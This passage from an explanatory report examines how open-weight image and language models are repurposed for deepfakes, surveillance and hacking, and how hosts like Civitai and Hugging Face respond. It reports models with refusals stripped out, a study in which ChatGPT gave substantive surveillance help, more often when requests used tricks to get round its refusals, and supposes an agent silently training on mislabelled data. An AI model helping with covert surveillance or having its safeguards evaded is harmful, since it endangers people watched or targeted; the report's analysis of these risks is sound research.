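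The release of a popular base model can also lead to more repurposing. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open image generator called Flux. By December, 44% of the new LoRAs for Flux on the site depicted real people. Flux gave a better base model to a community that already had the images, tutorials and motivation. Before releasing a specialised VLM, its developer could check whether a similar community is ready to adapt it.

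### What hosting sites remove

If sharing models makes misuse easy, the sites that host them are an obvious place to intervene. When Hawkins and colleagues collected their data, Civitai banned sexual or suggestive depictions of real people but didn't clearly ban the models that could produce them. An uploader could stay within the rules by posting only sample pictures that weren't sexual or suggestive. Hugging Face was stricter and prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents.

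Hugging Face's stricter rule may have helped. Among reasonably widely used versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion, another open generator, 3.8% on Hugging Face depicted real people, compared with 18.5% on Civitai. The difference can't all be attributed to the rule, because the researchers selected models slightly differently on each site and the sites attract different users. Nearly 200 models depicting real people also remained on Hugging Face despite the rule.

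In May 2025, soon after the study appeared, Civitai announced that it would remove every model that depicts an identifiable person. According to an amendment to the university's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), the ban covers all 35,000 models in the study. It makes such models harder to find, which probably matters to casual users. But it doesn't remove copies that people had already downloaded, and anyone with 20 photographs and a tutorial can still make a new model.

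Hosts face a harder decision over models that have only had their refusals removed. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face held more than 6,500 of these in July 2026, going by their tags. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. The developer of one program for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the program only turns a model into "an answering machine".

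Hugging Face has been inconsistent about removing models, even when their purpose is plain. In early October it took down a version of Z.AI's open language model GLM-5.3 that had no safeguards and that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. In November, another version without safeguards from the same uploader was still available, as were other people's models advertised for offensive hacking. Hugging Face didn't explain why it treated them differently.

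Z.AI was fairly careful in releasing GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, but it didn't prevent the altered copies.

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) suggests that hosts could set up a system for reporting and reviewing models that break the rules, and could check the documentation for some kinds of model before allowing an upload. The guidance concedes that these checks suit software badly, because developers revise it constantly, and that they might turn a neutral host into a publisher.

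Both measures rely mainly on what uploaders write about their models. This is a weakness because Hawkins and colleagues suspected that some uploaders were already disguising what their models were for. A small file that helps a VLM follow one person across several cameras could be labelled "retail analytics", and the label might be true. The host would have to run the file on a forbidden task to find out what it does, which is more work than reading a description.

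### When AI supplies the skill

Skilled labour was the largest cost in the invented project, at $24,000 of the $47,200, and is the cost AI is most likely to reduce.

If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, could do half of the skilled work, skilled time would fall to $12,000 and the total to $35,200, excluding the agent's cost. A novice with $30,000 still couldn't afford it. If a labelled dataset were public, the $21,200 total would fall to $17,200.

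The figure of one half is invented, like the others, and a beginner might save less because they may miss mistakes by the agent that an expert would often catch. If an agent trains the model on mislabelled images without alerting the beginner, fixing the problem could take more time than the agent saved. But agents will probably improve, and published weights will still be available when they do.

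Refusals may not prevent much of this help, since even openly worded requests often succeed. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) sent 110 surveillance-related requests to the public version of ChatGPT in spring 2026. Half were in plain language, such as a request to design a system that recognises faces on 500 cameras at once. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of these 55 requests, and with 40 of the 55 that used tricks to get round its refusals. Among the single-purpose categories, requests for help planning cameras and sensors succeeded most often, at 80%.

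Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is already available in manuals and forums, and they doubt that a skilled surveillance engineer would need a chatbot. But they think it could meaningfully help people with little skill, or a state with limited technical capacity, because it gathers scattered information, fits it to the user's situation and answers follow-up questions. They did not compare its answers with web search results, so the study doesn't measure marginal risk. One person judged all the answers, although two AI models mostly agreed with the judgements.

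Skilled people also use the help, whether or not they need it. Hussain and Vincent recount that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it had traced to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights protests on social media. The tool's developers could already program, so ChatGPT presumably saved them some time.

For the lone stalker and the small criminal group, cheaper skill weakens premise 3 more than cheaper computing did, because computing was already only $200 of the total. Cheaper skill does less to reduce the cost of data. In the invented project, collecting and labelling images made up 21% of the cost without an agent and 28% with one. AI can label images when it already has the answers, but it did badly on concrete damage when Rao withheld them.
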